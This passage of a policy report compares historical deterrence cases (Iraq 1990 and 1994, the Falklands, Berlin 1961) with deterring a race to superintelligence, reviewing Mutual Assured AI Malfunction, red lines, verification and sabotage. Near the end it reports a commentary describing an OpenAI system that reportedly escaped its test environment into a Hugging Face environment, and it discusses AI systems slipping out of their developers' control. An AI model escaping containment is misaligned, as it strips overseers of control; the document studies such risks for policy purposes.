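How much a promise would have added also depends on what Saddam already expected, and Mazarr and colleagues give three different answers. In their coding of the case, they list Iraq as uncertain whether the United States would respond. In their detailed history, they conclude that Saddam does not appear to have doubted that it would. In their final chapter, they say that Iraq attacked because it believed the United States would not respond. A clearer threat is an obvious remedy only if the last answer is right, and the Iraqi evidence supports that answer least.

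### When a threat confirms the fear

Janice Gross Stein, who developed the theory of motivated error with Lebow, thought deterrence was nearly impossible by the summer of 1990. She argued partly that officials in Washington doubted they had public support and so had no serious threat to make. But her main argument was that once Saddam had decided that the United States meant to undermine his regime, "reassurance and deterrence became virtually impossible", even with clear commitments and consistent signs of goodwill.

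Tariq Aziz's testimony supports her. He said Saddam believed that Bush had marked Iraq for destruction "with or without Kuwait", and that it was nonsense to think the Americans would not attack if Iraq invaded.

The model shows why such a belief would be so damaging. Suppose a leader expects the same war whether he attacks or not, so that the value of waiting, S, equals −C. The condition for attacking, (1 − p)G − pC > S, then reduces to

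(1 − p)(G + C) > 0

Unless the leader is certain of effective resistance (p = 1), attacking looks better to him, because it gives him some chance of keeping the prize and avoiding the war. A heavier penalty doesn't deter him, since he expects to suffer it even if he doesn't attack.

Saddam's position probably wasn't quite that extreme. He feared subversion, economic pressure and an Israeli air raid, all of which would have hurt him less than the war did. He was also still asking Kuwait for money two days before the invasion, which would have made little sense if he thought his destruction was certain. And Aziz had reason to present the decision as unavoidable, since he had taken part in it and it had turned out disastrously.

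Saddam also responded to at least one threat when he was already at war with the United States. According to Wafiq al-Samarrai, the intelligence officer, Saddam did not use chemical weapons against American forces in 1991 because he and his advisers were certain of a nuclear response. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that his suspicions had made him impossible to deter. He was easier to deter in this case, though, because he lost little by holding the weapons in reserve, whereas staying out of Kuwait would have left him with his debts.

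The more serious worry, raised earlier, is that a firm threat in July would also have made Saddam more afraid of waiting. To work, the threat had to increase his fear of invading more than his fear of holding back.

Mazarr and colleagues think deterrence had a better chance of working in early 1990, before Saddam had moved the Republican Guard south and when Washington could still have pressed Kuwait for concessions. By the summer, they argue, only complete Kuwaiti surrender to his demands would have prevented an invasion. That claim seems too strong, since Saddam was still bargaining, but an earlier effort would certainly have had more options.

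Their account of the August 2008 war in Georgia includes a clear warning that failed. American officials repeatedly told President Mikheil Saakashvili not to use force in South Ossetia, a breakaway province that Russia supported. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, recalled telling him, "No one will come to your aid, and you will lose." He attacked anyway, apparently because he thought a Russian invasion was coming or had already begun and that doing nothing would finish him politically. Rice was restraining a friend, and the punishment was to come from Russia, so the case differs somewhat from the failed deterrence in Kuwait. But Saakashvili's decision still fits Stein's argument, since he believed the warning and thought he had no better choice.

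The Berlin crisis of 1961 went better, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did get a better alternative. So many East Germans were fleeing to the West through Berlin that he wanted to force the Western powers out of the city, and he doubted that President Kennedy would resist. In July Kennedy said publicly that the United States would fight for West Berlin, and asked Congress for more troops. Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, find that by mid-August Khrushchev had largely stopped challenging Western rights there. That month, however, Kennedy also let East Germany build the Berlin Wall, which stopped people from fleeing. Mazarr and colleagues credit the combination of threat and concession. Accepting the Wall let Khrushchev back away from West Berlin without losing East Germany, though critics at the time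 thought it was weak.

In 1990 the nearest equivalent would have been a firm American commitment to defend Kuwait, combined with Kuwaiti concessions on debt and oil, but Washington offered neither.

### Saddam tries again

In 1994 Saddam faced a threat much like the clearer one that critics wish he had faced in 1990. At the start of October he sent two armoured divisions of the Republican Guard to within about 20 kilometres of the Kuwaiti border, bringing Iraqi forces in the area to about 80,000 men. UN sanctions had ruined Iraq's economy by then. In September, according to Herr's *Operation Vigilant Warrior* (1996), Saddam had halved food rations, and food prices had doubled in a day.

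President Clinton ordered troops to Kuwait on 8 October and publicly warned Iraq not to repeat its mistake. When Saddam moved up a third division, Clinton sent another 36,000 troops. The first Americans arrived within three days of the start of the crisis because the United States already kept tanks and other heavy equipment in Kuwait and only had to fly in the soldiers. On 10 October Iraq announced it was withdrawing the divisions. A month later it formally recognised Kuwait's sovereignty and its border.

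This is the best evidence that a clear threat could stop Saddam, provided that he really meant to invade, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a recording from about 9 or 10 October, he tells his inner circle that he moved the troops to create a crisis, so that France, Russia and China would help to get the sanctions lifted. He planned to end the crisis by having Iraq say that the divisions were finishing their training elsewhere. General Schwarzkopf guessed much the same at the time. He thought Saddam hoped that former President Jimmy Carter would fly in to negotiate, as Carter had recently done in North Korea and Haiti.

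But Ra'ad Hamdani, the Republican Guard officer, said that Saddam gathered the Guard's commanders that month and had his son Qusay announce a second invasion. Herr, who wrote before any Iraqi records were available, considered several motives and thought Saddam most likely wanted to seize some territory as a bargaining chip. Frederick and colleagues suggest that Saddam could have had both aims, starting with a crisis and taking more if nobody stopped him.

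That reading seems the most reasonable, since it fits both the recording and Hamdani's account. The recording is weaker evidence of peaceful intentions than it first appears, because Saddam was speaking after Clinton had ordered troops to Kuwait, and by then he had good reason to describe his original aim as modest.

If Saddam was keeping open the option of invading, the episode counts against Stein's argument in its strongest form. He still thought the Americans were his enemies, and his position at home was in some ways worse than in 1990, yet he backed down within days. But three things had changed besides the clarity of the threat. He had lost a war to the American army, so he knew what it could do. The United States had equipment in place. And he could retreat with little loss, because he had not yet taken anything.

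The kind of force threatened also mattered. Frederick and colleagues find that Saddam feared American ground troops far more than aircraft, because he thought only an invasion could remove him from power. Later in the decade the United States threatened him with air strikes several times, and carried them out, without the same effect. Those threats were fairly clear, but he had decided he could survive the strikes.

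### Kuwait in 1961 and the Falklands since 1982

Britain had protected Kuwait from Iraq once before. In June 1961, six days after Kuwait became fully independent, Iraq's ruler, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed the whole country. The emir asked for help, British troops began landing on 1 July, and within days several thousand were in place. Iraq did not attack, and an Arab League force took over from the British that autumn.

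Britain had two large advantages in 1961 that the United States did not have in 1990. Kuwait wanted the troops, and they arrived before an Iraqi army had gathered on the border. But there is little evidence that Qasim had prepared an invasion. The troops may have prevented a war, or Qasim may never have intended to do more than claim Kuwait in public.

The Falklands since 1982 look like another success for deterrence, though political changes in Argentina may also explain why it has not attacked again. Britain opened a new airfield there in 1985, with a runway long enough for airliners to bring in reinforcements, and has kept fighter aircraft and roughly a thousand service personnel on the islands. An Argentine planner can no longer hope to take the islands with few casualties and present Britain with a completed occupation. But Argentina's military regime also collapsed after its defeat,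 elected governments have run the country since December 1983, and its constitution now commits it to pursuing its claim to the islands in accordance with international law. The garrison has probably helped, but nobody can say how often, if ever, it has stopped an attack.

A clear threat before April 1982 would have been more likely to deter the junta than a similar threat was to deter Saddam. The junta's main mistake was to think that Britain wouldn't fight, and a visible commitment can correct that kind of belief. If the commanders put the chance of effective resistance at 5 percent, attacking looked worth 8. At 30 percent, it would have looked worth −2. A submarine and some frigates, sent openly and in place by early March, might have raised their estimate that much. The secret deployment of 1977 could not have done so, since Argentina probably never knew about it.

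Even this is less certain than it sounds. Britain's own commanders thought that deterring a full invasion would take a much larger force. News of ships on the way could have led the junta to invade sooner, as it did in late March, and a show of force might have ended the talks that had long made Argentina willing to wait. British ministers would also have had to decide that they would fight for the islands, a decision they made only after Argentina invaded.

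### Threats after the invasion

The British fleet and the UN deadline were clear threats, but they did not make Argentina or Iraq withdraw. By then the defenders were trying to compel a withdrawal rather than deter an invasion, and a threat strong enough to deter may be too weak to compel.

Suppose a leader expects an 80 percent chance of effective resistance, which would mean a loss of 30, and a 20 percent chance of a gain of 10. Fighting is worth 2 − 24 = −22 to him. Before the invasion, holding back is worth −10, so he holds back. After it, holding back means handing over territory that he has just told his people is theirs. If the humiliation and the resulting risk of a coup are together worth −25 to him, he stays and fights, even though the threat is the same and he believes it just as much.

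Frederick and colleagues cite an argument that Saddam thought he was more likely to keep power after losing a war than after giving in to the Americans. He did lose the war, and he stayed in power for another 12 years. Assurance was also a problem, because a leader who believes that his enemies want to destroy him will not expect them to stop when he withdraws, and may prefer to keep the territory to bargain with.

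The American record in other crises fits this pattern. Frederick and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the international crises they studied since 1946 escalated to major clashes or war. When the United States sent forces to support the threatened state, just over a quarter did, and none escalated when it deployed ground troops. Yet the states that received this help were no more likely than others to get what they wanted from the crisis. These figures are rough, because there were only about two dozen such deployments and the United States could choose where to send forces. But sending troops seems to work better for keeping a situation as it is than for reversing it.

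The autumn of 1990 may be an example of both. The American troops in Saudi Arabia failed to get Saddam out of Kuwait, but they had first gone there to stop him from going any further, and apart from the raid on Khafji, he didn't advance beyond Kuwait. Mazarr and colleagues count this as a success for deterrence, although it isn't clear that he ever planned to invade Saudi Arabia.

Compellence can work when the demand is small enough. In October 1994 the Security Council told Iraq to pull its extra divisions out of the south, and it complied. Saddam only had to give up a position on his own soil, and he could explain the deployment as training exercises.

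### Do tripwires deter?

People often suggest that a small American force in Kuwait would have made the commitment clear without words. Mazarr and colleagues think such a tripwire might at least have stopped Saddam from taking the whole country. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues more generally that even a small force without nuclear weapons behind it commits a government to respond, because national feeling prevents the government from abandoning its own soldiers.

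A more recent article, *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), urges the United States to stop assuming that small deployments have large effects. It argues that a small force can't keep an attacker from taking what he wants and digging in, and that its soldiers' deaths may not be enough to bring their country into the war. It says a force must be large enough to change the local balance of power if it is to deter.

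The second reason depends on how voters react when their soldiers are killed. The usual assumption is that they will demand escalation, but *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) describes this assumption as largely untested. Voters might want revenge or to protect their country's reputation. However, earlier research had found that casualties during a conflict reduce support for it.

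A tripwire would have had a particular weakness against Saddam, whose favourite example of American softness was the withdrawal from Lebanon after the Beirut bombing. He might well have expected the United States to withdraw again if he killed a few hundred Americans stationed in Kuwait City. Killing them would very likely have brought the United States into the war, as the invasion did without them, but deterrence depended on what he expected. A government can also remove a tripwire if it comes to fear being dragged into a war, and an attacker may wait for that.

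Statistical studies of larger deployments disagree about where troops deter best. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, find that deterrence is stronger when more of America's forces are on an ally's own soil, and fails more often when more of them are only nearby. They argue that troops on an ally's soil show America's commitment, which forces offshore leave uncertain. Frederick and colleagues find the clearest evidence of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, stationed in the wider region. Serious military disputes occur in about 3 percent of the cases in their data, and having about 100,000 such troops nearby is associated with roughly half that risk. They find no similar benefit from light ground forces inside the threatened country, and the presence of those forces is associated with more low-level disputes.

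The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Frederick and colleagues also find fewer serious disputes where heavy forces are inside the country, though that result rests largely on Cold War West Germany, and their warning about light forces rests almost entirely on Japan. They also separate tanks from infantry, while Gartzke and Kagotani compare shares of American capability by location. On either view, troops who can fight an invasion are more likely to deter one than a token force is. For Kuwait, that would have meant stationing a large American army in a country that had just refused joint exercises.

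### Why the successes are hard to read

Clear commitments almost always worked in the table of American cases, but this may overstate their effect, because governments don't make them at random. *Deterring Regional Aggressors in the Post-Cold War Era* (Nichiporuk, Arquilla and colleagues, 1995) points out that a believable commitment takes years, and considerable money and political effort, to establish, so a country can have only a few. It makes them where it cares most, and an attacker would expect a fight in those places even without a commitment.

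An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Of 40 disputes, half are over places that matter greatly to the defender and half are over places that don't. Attackers strike in 10 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second, whatever the defender says. The defender makes clear threats in 18 of the important disputes and in two of the others. We would expect about three attacks in the 20 disputes with clear threats (14 percent) and about nine in the 20 without (46 percent). Clear threats would seem to prevent about two-thirds of attacks, even though they have no effect on the attackers in this example.

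Something like this may be happening in RAND's data. Deterrence failed in 3 of the 22 completed cases where Mazarr and colleagues rated American interests as high, and in 8 of the 13 where they rated them as medium or low. Interests alone don't account for a row with no failures, so clarity may well add something, but the table can't show how much.

Selection can also have the opposite effect, making threats look less effective in studies of crises than they are. A government usually issues a specific warning only when an attack already looks likely, so its warnings go mostly to the opponents who are hardest to deter.

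The successes are also not all independent. Of the ten against highly motivated aggressors, four concern Taiwan and three concern South Korea, and Mazarr and colleagues count a long-standing commitment and the crises within it as separate cases. Another of the ten is Panama in 1989, where they count deterrence as successful until the United States invaded.

Hindsight can also affect the ratings. Anyone who knows that Iraq invaded will notice the disclaimers of July 1990. If Saddam had accepted money from Kuwait and not invaded, textbooks might now cite the naval exercise and the promise to support America's friends in the Gulf as an example of skilful signalling.

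The hardest problem is knowing whether there was anything to deter. Russian troops stopped short of Tbilisi, Georgia's capital, in 2008. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that Russia had little wish to take the city, although American officials could believe that their warnings had worked. The Soviet Union never attacked Iran during the Cold War, even though the American commitment was vague and Soviet forces had a local advantage, but there is little evidence that it wanted to. Herr points out that to learn from a failure we have to assume that some other action would have prevented the attack, and to learn from a success we have to assume that the attack would otherwise have happened. Leaders who decide against a war seldom leave a document explaining why, and even with recordings of Saddam, historians still disagree about what he meant to do in October 1994.

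## Clear limits in an AI race: what would be forbidden, and who could see it

A threat to defend Kuwait or the Falklands would have been easy to word, because everyone knew what an invasion was. A government that wants to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence must first decide what the rival must not do. It may fear the race because a rival that controls a superintelligence could dominate everyone else, and because a superintelligence that escapes the rival's control could endanger everyone, including the rival's own people.

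### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for deterring such a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished.

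Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have good reason to behave this way. A state with the only superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise to use the system peacefully, but nobody could hold it to that promise. They worry most about "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of one system, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They also think a state that ran such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

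Some scholars doubt that the winner could dominate. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people, would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. He concludes that even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. Mistaken beliefs can matter a great deal, as Saddam's fear of an American plot did in 1990.

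Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Most of these are deterrence by denial, because they would make the project fail. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain the steps to each other in advance, so nobody mistakes an attack on a computing project for the start of a war. They would also build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Inspections would help separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for agreements that each side can verify.

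Whether a rival would believe such threats, or feel provoked by them, is a separate matter from whether it would know what they forbade.

### A race has no border

It was clear on 2 August 1990 that Iraq had invaded Kuwait. But no particular day would mark the start of a bid for dominance in AI, because AI progress is gradual and partly hidden. Writers on MAIM mostly compare it with nuclear deterrence, so the comparisons here with 1982 and 1990 are this report's own inferences from the earlier evidence.

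The Argentine landing on Southern Thule is a closer parallel to an AI race than either invasion, because the party had an innocent explanation for being there and its arrival hardly seemed worth a war. A rival government would have the same difficulty deciding how to respond to a company that hands a little more of its research to AI systems every month. The company's innocent explanation would usually be true, since much of that work also improves products for sale.

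In the attack model, the rival's chance of noticing a project can decide whether a state races. Here p, the expected chance of effective resistance, is the chance that the rival notices the project in time, decides to act, and succeeds. Suppose a racing state thinks that its rival would act on good evidence 80 percent of the time and would then succeed 80 percent of the time. If the rival is certain to notice, p is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it has only an even chance of noticing, p is 0.32. Suppose also that winning the race is worth 30, sabotage would mean a loss of 30, and the state would lose nothing by holding back. The threshold is then 30/60, or 50 percent, so the state holds back in the first case and races in the second, although the rival's weapons and resolve are the same.

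Deterrence can also fail when a government sees an attack being prepared but misjudges the intent behind it. In July 1990 most American officials thought Saddam was bluffing, even though they could count the Iraqi troops near Kuwait.

### Automated research

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Hendrycks's example of a red line: "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". MIRI favours stopping advanced AI development altogether. It agrees that states can't be expected to do nothing while a rival races ahead, but it thinks this red line is set about as late as one could be.

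The limit takes one sentence to state, but the word "fully" leaves a large grey area. A company that kept one engineer to approve each experiment could say it was still within the limit while its AI systems did nearly everything else. MIRI compares this to salami slicing, because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly and no single increase would seem to justify an attack. A company is unlikely to cross the limit by accident overnight, but it could cross it gradually without anyone deciding to.

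From outside, chips running automated AI researchers look much like chips serving customers, so a rival would probably need spies to tell the difference. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, describes security at most AI labs as remarkably lax, which would make spying easier. Jason Ross Arnold is less hopeful in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. He thinks Chinese labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, which would let China see more of American progress than the United States could see of China's. He adds that a state can hardly tell whether a spy is checking on its progress or stealing its methods to get ahead.

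How much time rivals would have to respond is also in dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. If research runs ten times faster than normal and a rival needs three months to notice and respond, the racing state gains two and a half years of ordinary progress. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's research in a month, and at that speed the state would gain 30 years of progress during the same delay. These are forecasts, and a government relying on this red line would have to prepare for the faster ones.

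### Measured ability

A government could instead forbid AI systems that can do certain dangerous things, however their developers built them. According to MIRI, the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. These are close to what states fear. To turn them into limits, rivals would have to agree on tests and on the scores at which a system would be forbidden.

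The main trouble is that developers could cross a limit by accident. MIRI points out that they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at, for example, finding flaws in software. A model can also improve considerably after its main training, as developers refine it or connect it to other tools. And a model built for ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too.

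Argentina and Iraq could not have invaded by mistake, but an AI developer may be unable to tell whether its next model will cross the limit. A threat works by influencing a choice, and the only choice that keeps this developer safe is to stop well short of the limit. Suppose the limit is a score of 100 on some test, developers' forecasts can be off by 10 points, and a rival's estimate of the result can be off by another 20. A state that wants to be sure of avoiding sabotage must then aim no higher than 70. It gives up more by holding back, which lowers S, the value of not racing.

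A rival can test a model that a company has released, but not one that the company keeps to itself. The rival also can't rely on what the other side reports. In Fearon's account of bargaining, states exaggerate their strength to get better terms. But a state that fears sabotage has reason to understate its strength, and Arnold expects governments to spread false information that makes their AI look less advanced than it is.

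### Computing power and chips

A limit on the computing used to train a model, or on the number of advanced chips at one site, is much easier to state because it is a number. It would also be hard to break by accident, since a huge cluster of chips has to be assembled deliberately. It is the easiest limit to observe, too. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says satellites could easily find undeclared ones.

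But the amount of computing used for a model may not show how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between that amount and a model's scores on standard tests. When the models compared vary greatly in size, a correlation that high can still leave large differences between two models that used the same amount of computing. Arnold gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and equipment than American companies were using for their best models, and credited better algorithms among other things. Senior American officials said it surprised them. A computing limit would therefore need regular tightening as methods improved, and each tightening would need a new agreement or a new threat.

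Arnold also worries about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Such errors could be common. Suppose a country has 50 large computing projects, one of which is forbidden, and a rival's intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of forbidden projects and 10 percent of permitted ones. On average, they would flag 0.9 forbidden projects and 4.9 permitted ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

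Arms inspectors have solved a similar problem. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say that AI has no comparable test yet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally the same, so checking either means looking into a rival's military and economic secrets.

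MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for leading AI systems. Outsiders could then see a violation long before anyone had a dangerous system, which would leave time to correct a mistake. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. An earlier limit is the most promising way to make violations visible, but probably the hardest for governments to accept, because it would forbid what they and their companies are now spending heavily to do.

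### How vague a limit can be

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with a somewhat ambiguous limit and clarify it through continuing talks. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from an early act of sabotage that it had gone too far.

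The power grid is a weak example, because nobody knows whether a rival wanted to attack it. The legal comparison is also incomplete, because a court decides what is reasonable when two people disagree, but no court has authority over the United States and China. RAND's table of American attempts to deter territorial attacks has weaknesses, but it gives little support to the idea that vagueness helps. Sending a message through a small hostile act can also backfire. The junta treated Britain's dispatch of 22 marines to South Georgia as a reason to invade sooner.

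Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive when they say that the problems Arnold describes apply to the AI race as a whole. States that fear each other's projects and can't see them clearly may attack on bad information, whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. Agreed inspections would reduce that risk.

MIRI argues that the plan for getting those inspections is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only through inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each side's own spying and develop into shared verification. That solves the problem only if spying reveals enough at the start, which Arnold doubts.

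### The period before AGI

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the uncertainty is the main danger. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what they would refuse to tolerate. They assume the worst and may strike early rather than face a stronger enemy later. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes reaching AGI faster, with enough openness about test results and computing use for rivals to follow each other's progress. She also expects AGI to help governments predict how a crisis would unfold.

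The diagnosis fits 1990 quite well, since Saddam had to guess at an American policy that Washington had not settled. The remedy is less convincing. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in effect that speed makes companies careless. He writes that some used to hold a finished model back for many months, while outside testers now often get only days or weeks. Kreps also assumes the openness her argument needs, though she admits that a state that disclosed its progress while its rival hid its own could fall behind.

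Openness can also make a frightened state more dangerous. In March 1982 the junta concluded from newspaper reports about British ships that its chance to take the islands was about to disappear. If a government believes that superintelligence would let its rival dominate it, clear evidence that the rival is six months from building superintelligence gives that government a reason to act now. Openness is most reassuring when it shows that the other side is holding back.

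Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every valuable task on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody tries to shorten it, and governments have very little time to agree on limits.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, but neither had said in any of their announcements what level of AI development it would not tolerate.

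The US-China talks on AI go back to a summit in November 2023 and a first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the September round as the first official talks devoted to AI since Donald Trump returned to office. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements after President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. The White House said they had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and would open a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same steps but called the technology "AI".

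Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to the term. This makes a red line harder to draw, because a government that wanted to forbid superintelligence would now first have to explain that it didn't mean chatbots.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This limits how both countries use AI but not what they build. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. In the same interview, Bessent said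 that American labs had to keep their lead.

Trump and Xi also don't seem to share the fears behind MAIM. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi has said AI must develop under human control.

The incident channel could still be useful after an accident. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing mentions an OpenAI system that reportedly escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government could use the channel to explain that such an event was an accident rather than an attack. The channel would be much less useful for enforcing a limit that nobody had defined. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless both countries have agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds,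 their leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process".

The US and Chinese governments may have said more in private, but on the public record they resemble Britain in March 1982, which could not tell the junta it would fight for the islands because its ministers had not decided. Neither Washington nor Beijing can make a limit clear to the other until it has chosen one.

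## Believable threats and reassurance in an AI race

Even if a government had chosen a limit and could see a rival crossing it, it would have to persuade the rival's leaders to stop, and they might think that winning was worth a gamble. The attack inequality applies to racing as it does to invading. G is now the value of reaching superintelligence first, p is the chance that another state stops the project, C is the loss if that happens, and S is the value of holding back.

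The racing state will also try to deter sabotage, so a government that threatens sabotage faces a threat in return. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller examines how the United States or China could deter attacks on its own AI projects.

### Would a state attack a nuclear power's data centres?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM's threats are credible. In 2018 the United States announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who sabotaged an American project, even by hacking, could therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike would be riskier still. They might prefer to risk an American superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney add that people see training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. The racing state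 would then have the advantage that Galtieri and Saddam wanted from their quick seizures, because its rival would have to start the fighting.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and they think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

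Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney are wrong to judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. A state that sabotages an AI project acts before the danger arrives, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

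A threat to stop an AI project is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Stopping the project might remove the danger, so a government would have a selfish reason to carry out the threat, whereas retaliating after a nuclear attack saves nobody. The comparison with Iran is weaker, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Invented figures can illustrate when such a threat is believable. Suppose a government values domination by its rival at −100 and a nuclear war at −1,000, and sees a 20 percent chance that the rival's project will lead to domination. A missile strike would stop the project half the time, with a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. Striking would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 but add one of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, so the threat is a bluff. Now suppose the government puts the chance of domination at 80 percent and has a covert cyberattack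 that works equally well with a 1 percent risk of nuclear war. Attacking would then prevent an expected loss of 40 and add one of 10. The threat is most believable when the evidence of danger is strong and the attack is covert, but Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage.

A government could try to make its threat hard to abandon. Mueller mentions making public pledges that would embarrass a leader who broke them or, at the extreme, automating the response. Leaders dislike binding themselves, and Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often failed to act on their red lines in the past decade. A garrison is also hard to imagine, since no state would let foreign troops guard its data centres. Resident inspectors might be the closest substitute, because expelling them would be a visible act that others had promised to answer.

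The racing state can also commit itself. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its data centres and hides its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. If both governments bound themselves in these ways, each would make its threat more believable by giving up the option to back down.

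### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Threatening sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial, so the threat's force depends on whether the sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Michael Mazarr, lead author on RAND's 2018 study of deterrence, also writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a saboteur has other options, because the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years.

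A racing state that rebuilds after every attack needs only one attempt to succeed. If each act of sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success, the chance of stopping three attempts in a row is about 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each delay might still be worthwhile, because MAIM is meant to hold only until states can agree on limits they can verify.

Even reliable sabotage may not deter a leader much. Mueller, Mazarr and their colleague Iskander Rehman argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose winning is worth 30 and sabotage destroys a project worth 10. If the leader loses nothing by holding back, he races unless he puts the chance of effective sabotage above 30/40, or 75 percent. If he also loses the project by holding back, S (his payoff from holding back)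 is −10 and the threshold is 40/40, so he races unless he is certain that the sabotage will work. A leader who expects the same war whether he attacks or not is in the same position.

The objection is strongest against a demand to stop all advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the heaviest threats to fully automated research, so a state that complied could keep its ordinary AI industry and would lose much less. They also argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They don't believe a state would keep racing at all costs if it expected such a response. The junta and Saddam give some reason to doubt this, because neither withdrew when the response came. However, withdrawing would have meant giving up territory they had publicly claimed.

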